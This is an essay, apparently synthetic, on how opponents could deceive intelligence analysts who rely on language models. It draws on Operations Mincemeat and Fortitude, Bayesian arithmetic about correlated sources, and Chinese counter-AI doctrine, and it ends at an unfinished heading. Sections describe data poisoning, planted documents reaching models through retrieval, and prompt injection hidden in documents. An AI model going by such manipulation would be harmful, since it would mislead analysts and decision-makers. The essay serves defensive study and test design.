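# Deceiving intelligence analysts who work with language models

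## Denial, deception and what language models do for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts work out what foreign governments, armies and armed groups are doing, for people who have to act on the answer. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes this as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so intelligence officers collect and interpret the information for him. Their material includes agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite photographs, captured papers and ordinary news. Opponents know this, and they write or stage some of that material to mislead. Many analysts now use large language models, programs that generate text in response to text, to search, summarise and combine reports. A false document may therefore pass through a model before any person sees it, and sometimes the analyst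 will see only the model's summary.

Denial means keeping an opponent from observing something true, and deception means causing him to believe something false so that he acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, treat the two as a pair, because whoever spreads a cover story also has to hide the facts that contradict it. The Soviet Union did both near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, where it put its leaders' wartime headquarters deep underground and disguised the sites as research facilities. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) reports that a U.S. Air Force group saw through the disguise in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of overhead imagery and looking for anomalies.

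Deceptive material can be true. Bruce, a former CIA analyst, includes "true but tailored information" in his definition and lists open sources such as social media among the ways it can reach an intelligence service. A deception that changes what the enemy thinks but not what he does has failed by the standard of the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a public manual for planners.

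The manual distinguishes two kinds of deception by how they affect the enemy's uncertainty. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy several plausible accounts of what is coming, so that he hesitates or spreads his forces too thin. Ambiguity-decreasing deception builds on what he already believes until he is "especially certain and very wrong", as the manual puts it. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, calls the two kinds A-type and M-type (for "misleading"), using labels from the scholars Daniel and Herbig. The Army considers the misleading kind harder to plan because it requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy's intelligence system works. That system may now include a language model. A model that answers every question with a single confident paragraph could help create false certainty, and one that lists every possibility at equal length could add to the confusion.

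### An example from the 1991 Gulf War

In early 1991 an American-led coalition was preparing to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, with its main attack coming overland, well to the west. Its deception story, the false account it wanted the Iraqis to piece together, was that the main attack would go into Kuwait itself, with a supporting landing from the sea. The target, which in Army usage means the decision-maker with the authority to do what the deceiver wants, was the Iraqi command. The international press was an important channel, meaning any route by which information reaches the opponent. In an account published by the U.S. Navy, one officer who knew the plan recalls watching heavy media coverage of the landing rehearsals and knowing that it served the deception. Nobody had told the planners aboard the ships about the deception, and they expected to fight and die on the beaches.

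Very little of this required a lie, because the ships were there and the rehearsals took place. "We merely invited you to cover the exercises and you guys did the rest," a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1991). (Army rules now forbid deception that targets or misleads the American public or news media, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the 2019 manual came out.) The campaign also aimed to increase ambiguity. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* lists simply overloading the enemy with bogus inputs among the aims of General Boomer, the Marine commander.

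Tystad reports in *The Role of the Media in the Operational Deception Plan* that General Schwarzkopf, who led the campaign, credited the plan with keeping Iraqi forces focused on the wrong places. The Marine history makes the slightly weaker claim that the deception "appeared to be successful", judging by where the Iraqis were positioned and how they behaved. Both are the deceivers' assessments of their own work, a common weakness in the evidence on deception.

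People must have watched the television pictures, then selected and summarised what reached the Iraqi command. The Army calls such an intermediary a filter, which it defines as any node in a channel that aggregates or synthesises information, or adds bias to it, on the way to the target. The definition was presumably written with people and organisations in mind, but it also fits a language model that condenses two hundred reports into one page.

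### Which steps models now perform

Accounts of intelligence work divide it up differently, but the order is roughly this. Someone poses a question, collectors gather material, and translators put it into a usable language. Someone then triages the material, separating what is urgent from the rest. The analyst searches for other relevant material, summarises long documents, weighs the sources, combines them into a judgement and drafts a report for colleagues to review. Language models can do some version of the triage, translation, search, summary, combining of sources and drafting. Officially, people still decide how far to trust a source.

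On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards, assist with triage and flag trends for people to examine. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Most of this was still a plan, but he also said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

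Intelligence agencies are also turning to AI to search their data. In the prepared text of a speech on 30 June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (CIA, 2026), John Ratcliffe described "widespread adoption of AI" at the CIA and a drive to standardise and connect its data and make it easier to find and use. In September, the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, said that AI would do "much faster" some tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the U.S. military already uses a related system, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. It also warns that relying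 on AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

How much a deceiver gains depends on which step the model performs. In triage, the model may rank a true report too low for it to reach anyone who could recognise it. A summary can omit qualifications, such as a note that the source had no direct access to what he described. Combining sources is probably the step most vulnerable to deception, because analysts gain confidence when separate reports agree. That agreement can come from circular reporting, in which others repeat a single report without saying so and it gets counted several times. It can also come from fabricated consistency, in which the deceiver supplies all the reports but makes them look independent.

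Bruce describes a suspected case from the 1980s. White House staff noticed that themes in Soviet propaganda aimed at Western academics and journalists also appeared in secret American reporting from clandestine sources. Some wondered whether the agencies were passing on Soviet disinformation as official intelligence. Software that merges open and secret sources might treat such an overlap as confirmation. It might equally alert someone to the overlap, depending largely on whether anyone has asked it to look for one.

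Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College study of AI in command systems, cites a report that one Army unit used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. He argues that in such systems the machine sorts data, correlates signals and proposes explanations, while people shift from assembling the intelligence picture to interpreting it. If so, fewer people will have read the underlying reports closely enough to notice an odd one. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, is more hopeful. It argues that AI tools can record the hypotheses and source judgements that are usually missing from a finished report, which would let a reviewer trace a bad conclusion to the document behind it.

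### Three routes into the model

An opponent's text can reach a language model through its training data, retrieval, or the context of a single question, and different people can add text to each.

Training data is the text from which a developer builds the model, much of it collected from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to add to it, but they can't control whether the developer collects the page, whether filtering removes it, or how much it counts among billions of others. They also have to publish well before anyone asks the question they care about. But text that does influence the model may affect every user, and the model's answer comes with no source document for an analyst to inspect. If an agency trains a model further on its own files, the people who wrote those files can also influence it, including any agent the opponent controls.

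Retrieval is a search step that selects documents and gives them to the model when a question comes in. If the search covers the open web, anyone can publish text for it to find. A planted document is a false or misleading text meant for the opponent's analysts or their software, and a deceiver can get one into a closed archive without breaking in. He can give it to a double agent, or send a false message over a radio link he knows the other side monitors, and the agency's own collectors then file the result. Joining up an agency's holdings, as Ratcliffe proposes, brings more genuine evidence within reach of each search, but it also carries a planted report to analysts who would never have opened the original file.

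A deceiver could also break into the systems that analysts use. According to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), which relays reporting by Nextgov, hackers attacked an unclassified system that analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to examine open sources. Officials reportedly said that classified systems were unaffected. It is unknown what the intruders took, if anything. An intruder who could also alter files in such a system could plant false material directly among the documents that a language model retrieves.

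The context is all the text a model receives when it answers, including the question and any attached documents. Retrieved documents end up there too, but on the third route a person chooses the text, as when an analyst attaches a captured letter or pastes in an email. The analyst and the agency control this route, and an opponent can put text there only by producing something an analyst thinks worth attaching. That document may then be the only evidence the model has. The Army warns its planners that intelligence services distrust windfalls, so analysts have reason to ask how they got a document, but the model has only the text unless someone adds that history, which is usually missing.

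The routes also differ in what the deceiver can learn afterwards. Godson and Wirtz list feedback among the things a successful campaign needs, since the deceiver has to know how the target is interpreting the story to adjust it. With a public chatbot, he can ask questions and see whether its answers repeat his story. He can't question a classified system, so he would have to infer the result from what the other side does.

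### False documents, hidden instructions and invented errors

A wrong sentence in a model's answer can have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, an analyst might ask where an enemy brigade is, and the model might answer "north of the river" when the brigade is in the south.

A language model's summary might wrongly place a brigade in the north for several reasons. In the simplest case, a planted document gave the false location and the model summarised it faithfully. This is deception by false content. The software worked as its makers intended, and a human reader might have made the same mistake. The error could also come from prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document gives the model instructions, for example to leave out every report that mentions the south. Here the opponent is manipulating the software's behaviour, and a person reading the same page might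 notice nothing or merely find it strange. It is also possible that no document mentioned the north and the model made it up. Developers usually call this hallucination, and it can happen without an opponent.

Checking a false answer against its sources helps separate some of the possible causes. If the answer wrongly places a brigade in the north and a cited document does too, the fault lies in the document, and someone still has to find out whether its author lied or made a mistake. If no source supports the claim, the model more likely invented it or followed a hidden instruction. A filter for hidden instructions will not stop a planted report that contains none, and neither will a rule that every sentence must cite a source. The causes can also combine, as when a model adds an invented detail that makes a planted report more convincing. *US military had close call after using AI for false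 intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an AI-assisted report from spring 2026 that contained the false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. After such an incident, investigators have to establish which of these happened before anyone can sensibly call it deception.

### Two comparisons

Evidence that a false document can fool a model does not show that using the model makes deception easier, because people fall for false documents too. Two comparisons help separate the question of whether a model can be fooled from the question of whether it helps a deceiver fool the analyst.

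In the model comparison, a model answers the same question with and without the false material. The difference between its answers is the effect of the false material on the model. In the analyst comparison, analysts who work with the model and analysts who work without it face the same deception. The model amplifies deception only if the analysts who have it end up more deceived than those who do not.

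A model can be vulnerable to planted documents and still make the analysts who use it harder to deceive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the false answer in 5 cases out of 100 without planted documents and in 40 with them. The documents have added 35 errors, so the model is plainly vulnerable. Suppose also that analysts using this model accept the false story in 35 cases out of 100. If analysts working alone accept it in 50, the model has protected its users, perhaps by turning up contrary reports that they had no time to find. If analysts working alone accept it in only 20, the same model, with the same error rates, has amplified the deception.

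Pfaff reaches a similar position by considering system design. He argues that armies should judge the whole arrangement of people, data and machines, not just the model's performance. He opens with a hypothetical case in which software flags an oddly dispersed group of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suspect that it may be a feint, or cover for something more valuable, and adjust the software to look for further signs of either. Without being prompted, the software also checks intelligence and operational reporting for a precedent. The soldiers and the software both help test the suspicion, though the case is an illustration and not a trial.

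A researcher can run the model comparison thousands of times without recruiting anyone. The analyst comparison needs people, preferably trained ones, and care over what to hold constant. Both groups should have the same time and archive, but they will read different documents, and that difference is part of the model's effect. The Army's manual includes a principle, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking the real situation. The principle also holds that the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe him. A model that searches more of the archive could therefore help or harm the analyst, depending on how much of the archive the opponent has written.

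The measure also has to suit the kind of deception. Counting wrong answers will reveal deception meant to mislead, but deception meant to confuse shows up as delay or lost confidence in a correct view. An analyst who distrusts every report cannot be fooled by a planted document, so a fair test also includes cases in which every report is honest and counts the true reports each group rejects.

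## Planted papers and coordinated false reports: Operations Mincemeat and Fortitude

In 1943 and again in 1944, the Allies led German intelligence to expect an invasion in the wrong place. Operation Mincemeat relied mainly on one briefcase of false letters, while Operation Fortitude South used hundreds of reports that seemed to come from separate sources. Both operations show what a skilled deceiver supplies and how trained analysts can go wrong even when they use no software. Only people read the letters and reports, so neither operation can show how a language model would have handled them.

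### The letters on the body

By early 1943 the Allies had chosen Sicily as their next target after North Africa. Sicily was an obvious choice, so British intelligence tried to persuade Germany that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead. The officers Ewen Montagu and Charles Cholmondeley obtained the body of a man who had died from eating rat poison. They dressed it as a fictitious Royal Marines officer, Major William Martin, and gave it a briefcase of letters. On 30 April a submarine released the body off the south-west coast of Spain. Spain was officially neutral, but the planners knew that its officials cooperated with the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service.

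The planners chose letters between senior commanders over a formal invasion plan because, according to The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler*, they thought letters would be more impressive. They put the secrets among personal gossip. One letter was from General Nye, a senior officer in London, to General Alexander in North Africa. Another, from Lord Mountbatten to Admiral Cunningham, hinted at Sardinia through a joke about sardines. The major also carried "pocket litter", the small personal items that make an invented person look real. Sky History lists a stern letter from his father, a receipt for an engagement ring, two love letters and a bank's demand that he repay an overdraft of £79 19s 2d. None of these items mentioned Greece, but they made the courier, and so the letters, more believable.

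One reason this might work, according to the U.S. Army manual on deception, is that people tend to believe information they have earned more than information they are given. The Germans had to get the papers from the Spanish and interpret the joke for themselves.

The letters also described Sicily as the cover target, the place the Allies would only pretend to attack. They gave the landing in Greece the code name Husky, which was the real code name for the invasion of Sicily. If the Germans later noticed preparations against Sicily or overheard a mention of Husky, they would already have a false explanation. This was perhaps the cleverest part of the plan, because it weakened true evidence that the British could not hide.

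Baron Alexis von Roenne, the German army's chief intelligence analyst, signed the first full assessment on 11 May. Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), an extract from Ben Macintyre's history of the operation, shows how closely he analysed the letters. He compared the divisions they named with what he knew of those units. Two brigades of one division were still fighting in North Africa, so he estimated that Germany had at least two or three weeks to reinforce Greece. He also considered whether the British knew about the leak and might change their plans, and he proposed deceiving them in return by pretending to reinforce Sicily.

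Von Roenne did far less to find out whether the letters were genuine. In his checks, he assumed the story was true and worked out what followed from it. The Germans had not examined the body, and they had held the original letters for only an hour, too short for forensic tests. He had only a second-hand account from the Abwehr's Madrid station, and his office usually distrusted uncorroborated Abwehr reports. He nevertheless called the circumstances, form and contents "absolutely convincing proof of the reliability of the letters".

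Others in the chain had reasons to want the letters to be real. The Abwehr's man in Huelva had his reputation at stake, and an officer in Madrid, whom the Nazis would have classed as a Jew, was safer with a success to his name. Macintyre suspects that von Roenne, who loathed Hitler, endorsed the letters knowing that they were false. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, which discusses a book on wartime deception, instead treats him as a significant example of deception and self-deception. If Macintyre is right, Mincemeat is weaker evidence that good forgeries fool careful analysts, but it shows that an assessment can look thorough and still mislead everyone who relies on it.

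The British could follow the letters a long way into the German system. A senior Abwehr officer had inspected the resealed envelopes before Spain returned them, but British technicians examined the letters under a microscope and found that someone had opened them, which proved only that somebody had read them. On 12 May Montagu received a decrypted message in which the German operations staff repeated the false plan for Greece, which showed that the story had reached the high command. Further decrypts indicated that German forces were moving to defend Sardinia, Corsica and Greece, as Damn Interesting's *Mincemeat and the Imaginary Man* recounts, and a cable to Churchill read "Mincemeat Swallowed Whole."

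Mincemeat's own contribution is harder to judge because it was part of a wider deception, Operation Barclay, in which the Allies created a fictional army in Cairo, recruited Greek interpreters and stockpiled Greek maps and currency.

### An army that did not exist

By 1944 the Germans expected an invasion of northern France. The Allies planned to land in Normandy, and Fortitude South was meant to convince the Germans that the invasion would take the shortest sea crossing, from Dover to the Pas-de-Calais. The deception centred on the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), a largely fictional force supposedly gathering in south-east England under General Patton.

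Double agents were the most important channel. According to HistoryNet, the British had found and turned every German spy in the country, about two dozen in all. For years these agents sent the Abwehr information that was authentic, new and interesting, but either of little value or certain to come out anyway. The most successful was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages from January 1944 to D-Day.

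Other channels carried matching evidence. American and British signals units simulated the radio traffic of an army in Kent, according to *Fortitude South*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of an Army intelligence article. WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing* lists sham camps, airfields, aircraft, landing craft and tanks; controlled leaks through diplomats; and soldiers who wore FUSAG insignia and dropped false hints in public. One German listening to the radio and another reading agents' reports could each have believed that the other had confirmed his conclusion.

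One channel was an honest witness, the captured German general Hans Cramer. The British were sending him home and let him see a huge build-up of troops on the way, with false road signs that made him think he was in south-east England. Brent Douglas Dyck, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that Cramer dined with Patton and later described all this to Rommel in France. An interrogator looking for signs of lying would have found none, because Cramer believed his account and was wrong only about where he had been.

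The deceptions worked partly because the Germans had little other reliable intelligence. The NSA says in a short history of these operations that they were possible because the British had denied the Germans most other sources. A few genuine agents in Kent could have reported that the camps were empty.

The Germans still believed the story after the landing. Three days after D-Day, as Christopher Klein recounts, Garbo told Berlin that the Normandy attack was a diversion. This was plausible because FUSAG, the imaginary army, had not yet moved and, as far as Berlin knew, could still cross to Calais.

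The Allies again used decrypted German messages, known as Ultra, to check whether the deception was working. BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes one message that gave them confidence that thousands of German troops would stay at Calais. Field Marshal von Rundstedt also cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Keitel. These citations are better evidence of Garbo's influence than the troops' position, because the Germans already thought Calais was the most likely target and might have kept strong forces there without his reports.

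Deceivers can misread such signs too. A related operation tried to make the Germans expect an attack on Norway. When Ultra showed that German troops were staying there, the planners in London took this as proof of success. According to *FM 90-2*, an older U.S. Army deception manual, they were completely wrong. Hitler considered Norway his "zone of destiny" and would have kept the troops there anyway.

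### Why existing beliefs are the easier target

Both operations reinforced something the Germans were already inclined to believe. Hitler worried about losing the Balkans, which supplied copper, bauxite, chrome and oil, and his advisers expected the main landing in France at the Pas-de-Calais. It is generally easier to get a target to keep a belief than to change it, which the Army calls Magruder's principle. John Magruder was a general in the American Civil War who faced a much larger army under George McClellan. McClellan already thought he was outnumbered, and Magruder encouraged that belief.

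*FM 90-2* supports the principle with a historical database in which 110 of 131 cases, or 84 percent, exploited what the enemy already believed. Surprise was also more likely in those cases. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites similar figures from the historian Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Attempted deceptions succeeded 91 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The success rates are probably too high to generalise from, because a deception that failed quietly is less likely to end up in a collection of surprises. Heuer also notes that successful deceptions attract more attention from historians than cases without deception.

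Richards Heuer, writing at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, took his explanation from experimental psychology. People tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is unclear. Intelligence analysts often start on a problem when very little is known about it, so their early guesses rest heavily on expectation. Those guesses then resist change, because new reports usually arrive a few at a time and an analyst can fit each one into the existing picture without reconsidering the whole. Heuer says a secret American review found this pattern in analysts' work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and rarely examined the accumulated evidence.

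Several of the biases he describes apply to Fortitude. People are more confident in a conclusion drawn from a few consistent reports than in one drawn from more evidence with some contradictions, so a deceiver benefits from controlling as many channels as possible. People also overlook missing evidence. They tend to judge a source either reliable or unreliable, then ignore the sources they reject and treat a report from a source they accept as certain, even if it is only 80 percent likely to be accurate.

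An impression can outlast the evidence that created it. Heuer gives the extreme example of a German agent under British control. The British wanted the Germans to discover that he had changed sides, because exposing him would make their other double agents look more trustworthy. They had him behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans still refused to believe he was disloyal.

Extra suspicion is a poor remedy because it will probably lead an analyst to dismiss the evidence that least fits his expectations. If the deceiver has followed Magruder's principle, that is the true evidence. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets that were fabricated and rejected four of the five that were genuine. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern makes sense, since a deceiver writes false plans to fit the reader's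 expectations, while real plans may surprise him. In 1940, for example, Belgian authorities captured real German attack plans after a forced landing and took them for a deception because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless.

Heuer recommends that analysts write down several explanations, including ones without deception, and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. They should also ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true, and whether anyone has seen it. Deception checklists now include some of the same questions. Heuer acknowledges that most of his evidence came from laboratory experiments, though experienced analysts on his training courses broadly agreed that the findings described their work. The evidence is also about human minds, and a language model may have quite different weaknesses.

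### What five agreeing reports are worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy will attack in the north, and then receives five reports that the attack is coming there. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it is three times as likely if the attack is coming in the north as if it is not. How much should the analyst's belief rise?

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 20 percent is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

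0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 60.75

Odds of 60.75 are a probability of 60.75 / 61.75, or about 98 percent. Suppose instead that four of the reports copy the fifth. The copies add no evidence, so the analyst should multiply by 3 only once. The odds become 0.75 and the probability is about 43 percent. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports becomes almost sure of an attack he had thought unlikely, though he has only one piece of moderately good evidence.

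That covers honest copying, or circular reporting. With fabricated consistency the source itself may belong to the enemy. Let *c* be the probability that the enemy controls it. A genuine source reports a northern attack with probability 0.6 if one is coming and 0.2 if it is not. A controlled source always reports the falsehood, so it reports a northern attack whenever none is coming and never when one is. The probability of receiving the report is then:

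- if the attack is coming in the north: 0.6 × (1 − *c*)
- if it is not: 0.2 × (1 − *c*) + *c*

The likelihood ratio is the first line divided by the second. The report provides no evidence either way when the two are equal, which happens when 0.6 − 0.6*c* = 0.2 + 0.8*c*. That gives *c* = 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29 percent.

| Chance that the enemy controls the source | Likelihood ratio of the report | Belief after one report, starting from 20% |
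|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 43% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 29% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11% |

A source can therefore be more likely genuine than not and still deserve no weight. If the chance that it is not genuine is above 29 percent, its report should make the analyst think a northern attack less likely than before. The table also shows how much error the yes-or-no habit that Heuer describes can cause. An analyst who is 80 percent sure that a source is genuine, but treats it as certainly genuine, will raise his belief in a northern attack to 43 percent when the evidence justifies only 25.

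Fortitude corresponds to a harsher version, in which one enemy may control all five sources at once. If he does, they all report the falsehood. If he does not, they are independent, and the chance that all five report a northern attack is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, even when one is coming. The same multiplication then gives:

- if the attack is coming in the north: 0.6⁵ × (1 − *c*)
- if it is not: 0.2⁵ × (1 − *c*) + *c*

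Even a 1 percent chance that one deceiver controls all five sources lowers the belief their reports justify from 98 percent to about 65 percent. A 5 percent chance lowers it to about 27 percent, and at a little over 7 percent the reports provide no evidence at all. This is because imperfect sources rarely all agree, while a deceiver who controls them all can make them agree every time.

These results depend on the invented figures and on the assumption that a controlled source always reports the falsehood. If the enemy instead had the source report a northern attack regardless of his real plan, the report would become weaker evidence of that attack as *c* rose, but never evidence against it. At *c* = 29 percent, the likelihood ratio would still be about 1.7. It is reasonable to assume that the source always reports the falsehood in a case like Fortitude, where the planners knew the real target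 and chose a story that pointed to a different one.

In practice, *c* is hard to estimate. The British had their controlled agents send true reports for years, which defeated the obvious method of checking how often a source had been right. If a controlled agent is as likely as a genuine one to send accurate trivia, then the trivia is almost no evidence of who controls him (its likelihood ratio is about 1). A better test would be information that a genuine agent would report and a deceiver would withhold, but an analyst will rarely know in advance what that is.

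### What these techniques would test in a model

A deceiver has to know a model's existing beliefs before exploiting them. Training gives the model some expectations about where an army would attack, and the wording of the analyst's question may add others. An experimenter could give the model the same reports with different questions and see whether its conclusion changes. Such experiments could test whether the model gives a contrary report less weight when the question already assumes an answer. They could also test how it treats a contrary report that a planted document has explained in advance, as the Mincemeat letters did for reports pointing to Sicily.

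Agreement among channels needs a different test. A model that reads fifty reports together could notice a shared phrase or mistake that Heuer's analysts, working day by day, would have missed. Researchers have since tested this with copied sources. Fortitude suggests a harder case, in which the reports share an author but no wording, and no single document looks suspicious. A test of this case would give a model such a set and check whether its analysis considers who could have produced all of it.

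True details in a false document make it hard to know what to check. A model can quickly confirm that a named division exists, as von Roenne's staff could. A test should measure whether a correct detail makes the model more confident in the unchecked claim beside it. It should also measure whether the model can separate facts that support a document's contents from facts about where the document came from, and report that the second kind are missing. The test should include genuine documents that look too good to be true, like the plans captured in Belgium.

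A deceiver with a copy of the model an agency uses could also test a story on it before planting anything, which the British had no way to do with von Roenne. He still wouldn't know which other documents the agency held or how its analysts would interpret the model's answer.

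## Chinese and American plans for deceiving an opponent's military AI

Allied planners in 1944 only had to fool people, but an army today may also have to fool its opponent's software. Chinese and American officers have both written about how to do this. Most of their published work concerns software that recognises vehicles, ships and aircraft. Much less of it concerns software that reads text, although that kind matters more to an analyst who works with a language model.

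### Counter-AI warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), train their troops in "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham (2025) describe the idea in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, citing the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, among other sources. A May 2025 article in PLA Daily recommended attacking the opponent's data, algorithms and computing power all at once.

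Attacks on data change what the system takes in. Troops can disguise a vehicle to look like a different one on radar and heat sensors, or insert corrupted examples into the opponent's data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its answers. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to electronic noise that keeps the opponent's computers busy. The same three categories could apply to text, although most of the reported examples involve sensors.

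| Target | Reported methods against cameras and radar | Possible equivalent against software that reads |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Camouflage, decoys, false radar and heat signatures | Planted documents |
| Algorithms | Inputs designed to cause misidentification | Prompt injection |
| Computing power | Electronic noise, strikes on data centres and links | Floods of worthless documents, or the same strikes |

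Success in deceiving sensors is weak evidence that deception with text will also succeed. A decoy gun only has to look real while someone is watching it, but a forged order has to agree with everything else in the archive. It usually also has to persuade the reader of something no camera can see, such as what a general intends to do.

The most detailed account is of a drill at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side used AI-assisted targeting and fired at the decoys, and its fire revealed where its own guns were. By the time the exercise stopped, Blue had lost more than half its fire units. The deception changed what Blue did, so it passes the U.S. Army's test of success. But the account comes from the winning commander, and it does not show that AI made Blue easier to fool, because it includes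 no comparison with a Blue force that chose its targets without AI.

Other training teaches troops to recognise decoys, as in August 2023, when a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so that its pilots would learn to tell them apart. Chinese companies sell equipment both for deceiving an opponent and for detecting deception, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and devices that generate false radar targets. A few of their products deal with text. Tencent Cloud offers tools that monitor a language model's inputs and outputs and block prompt injection and tainted data. RealAI sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool models. The companies market these tools as defences, but Singer and Graham point out that users can also learn from them how to attack.

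PLA writers also worry about their own officers. An April 2025 article in PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on AI, and proposed war games in which they practise spotting and overruling its bad advice. Such games could approximate the comparison between analysts with and without a model if instructors also count how often officers reject good advice.

### What the Chinese military has asked companies to build

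The PLA's tenders are more specific than its doctrine. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then reviewed a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese. Most requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

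The requested systems most vulnerable to deceptive text were decision-support systems that draw strategic judgements from open sources. The PLA wanted to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. In one tender, it asked for software that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of events and predict "the future direction of such events". In another, it asked for several large models that would work together on text, speech and images from news and government sources. Other tenders covered translating English and Ukrainian documents, summarising foreign think tank reports, and automatically writing weekly and monthly reports.

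These systems collect from the open web, so a deceiver can reach them just by publishing. Suppose he wants the PLA to believe that unrest is growing in a quiet city, and he gets a false account of a riot onto a news site. The system collects the page, translates it and extracts the event, and a forecasting model adds it to a trend. A person reading the original might have noticed that the site was new or that no other paper in the city mentioned a riot. But by the time an officer sees the trend, the event may be just a row with a date and a place. If three other sites copied the story, there may be four rows, and this circular reporting will make the trend look stronger.

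The deceiver has difficulties too. He doesn't know which sites the system reads or how much weight it gives them. A system that collects widely may also take in a hundred ordinary reports from the same city that don't mention a riot. Those reports help only if the system treats the lack of any mention as evidence, which people are bad at doing.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This fits poorly with the advice in PLA Daily, because officers may hesitate to overrule software that their superiors bought out of distrust in the officers' judgement.

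The PLA also asked for tools to produce false material and to detect it. One tender described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a library from which users could make fakes. Another, for a detector, specified four detection models and three sets of test data.

The study covers only public documents and does not count the requests by type. An outsider would struggle to check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the study omits citations to individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive. Its authors say they cannot tell whether any company delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted one.

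### Chinese military language models

*Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, uses patents, procurement records and research papers to examine how the PLA uses generative AI for intelligence. In June 2024, for example, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions described a model for open-source military intelligence that they had built from Meta's Llama 13B. They said it could support intelligence analysis and command decisions, but that the language models of the time hallucinated too much for direct use in open-source work.

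Recorded Future thinks the PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 and is likely using them for intelligence. The second judgement relies on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, and Recorded Future warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. If the claim is true, a foreign adversary trying to deceive the PLA could test a false story on a downloaded DeepSeek model, though the PLA's specialised version might respond differently.

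In a patent application from December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on open sources, agents' reports, intercepted signals, geospatial intelligence and technical intelligence. The model was meant to support every phase of intelligence work. An opponent could also corrupt such a model by getting false reports into its training data. If one of the agents turned out to be working for the other side, his handlers could withdraw his reports from the archive, but removing the reports' influence from the model would be much harder.

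In November 2023 a group at China's Academy of Military Science warned that competitors could mislead Chinese assessments of foreign defence technology with fake technical documents written by generative AI. The group recommended introducing the technology gradually, combining human and machine work, and developing ways to trace and verify AI-generated content. It also thought models might protect analysts by suggesting other scenarios and checking conclusions for bias, similar to what Heuer recommended for people. Recorded Future notes that Chinese counterintelligence could use the same kind of fakes against Western analysts.

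Recorded Future also warns that a model built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. Such a model would help a deceiver who followed Magruder's principle, because he could make a good guess at its existing biases and write his story to match them.

### American proposals

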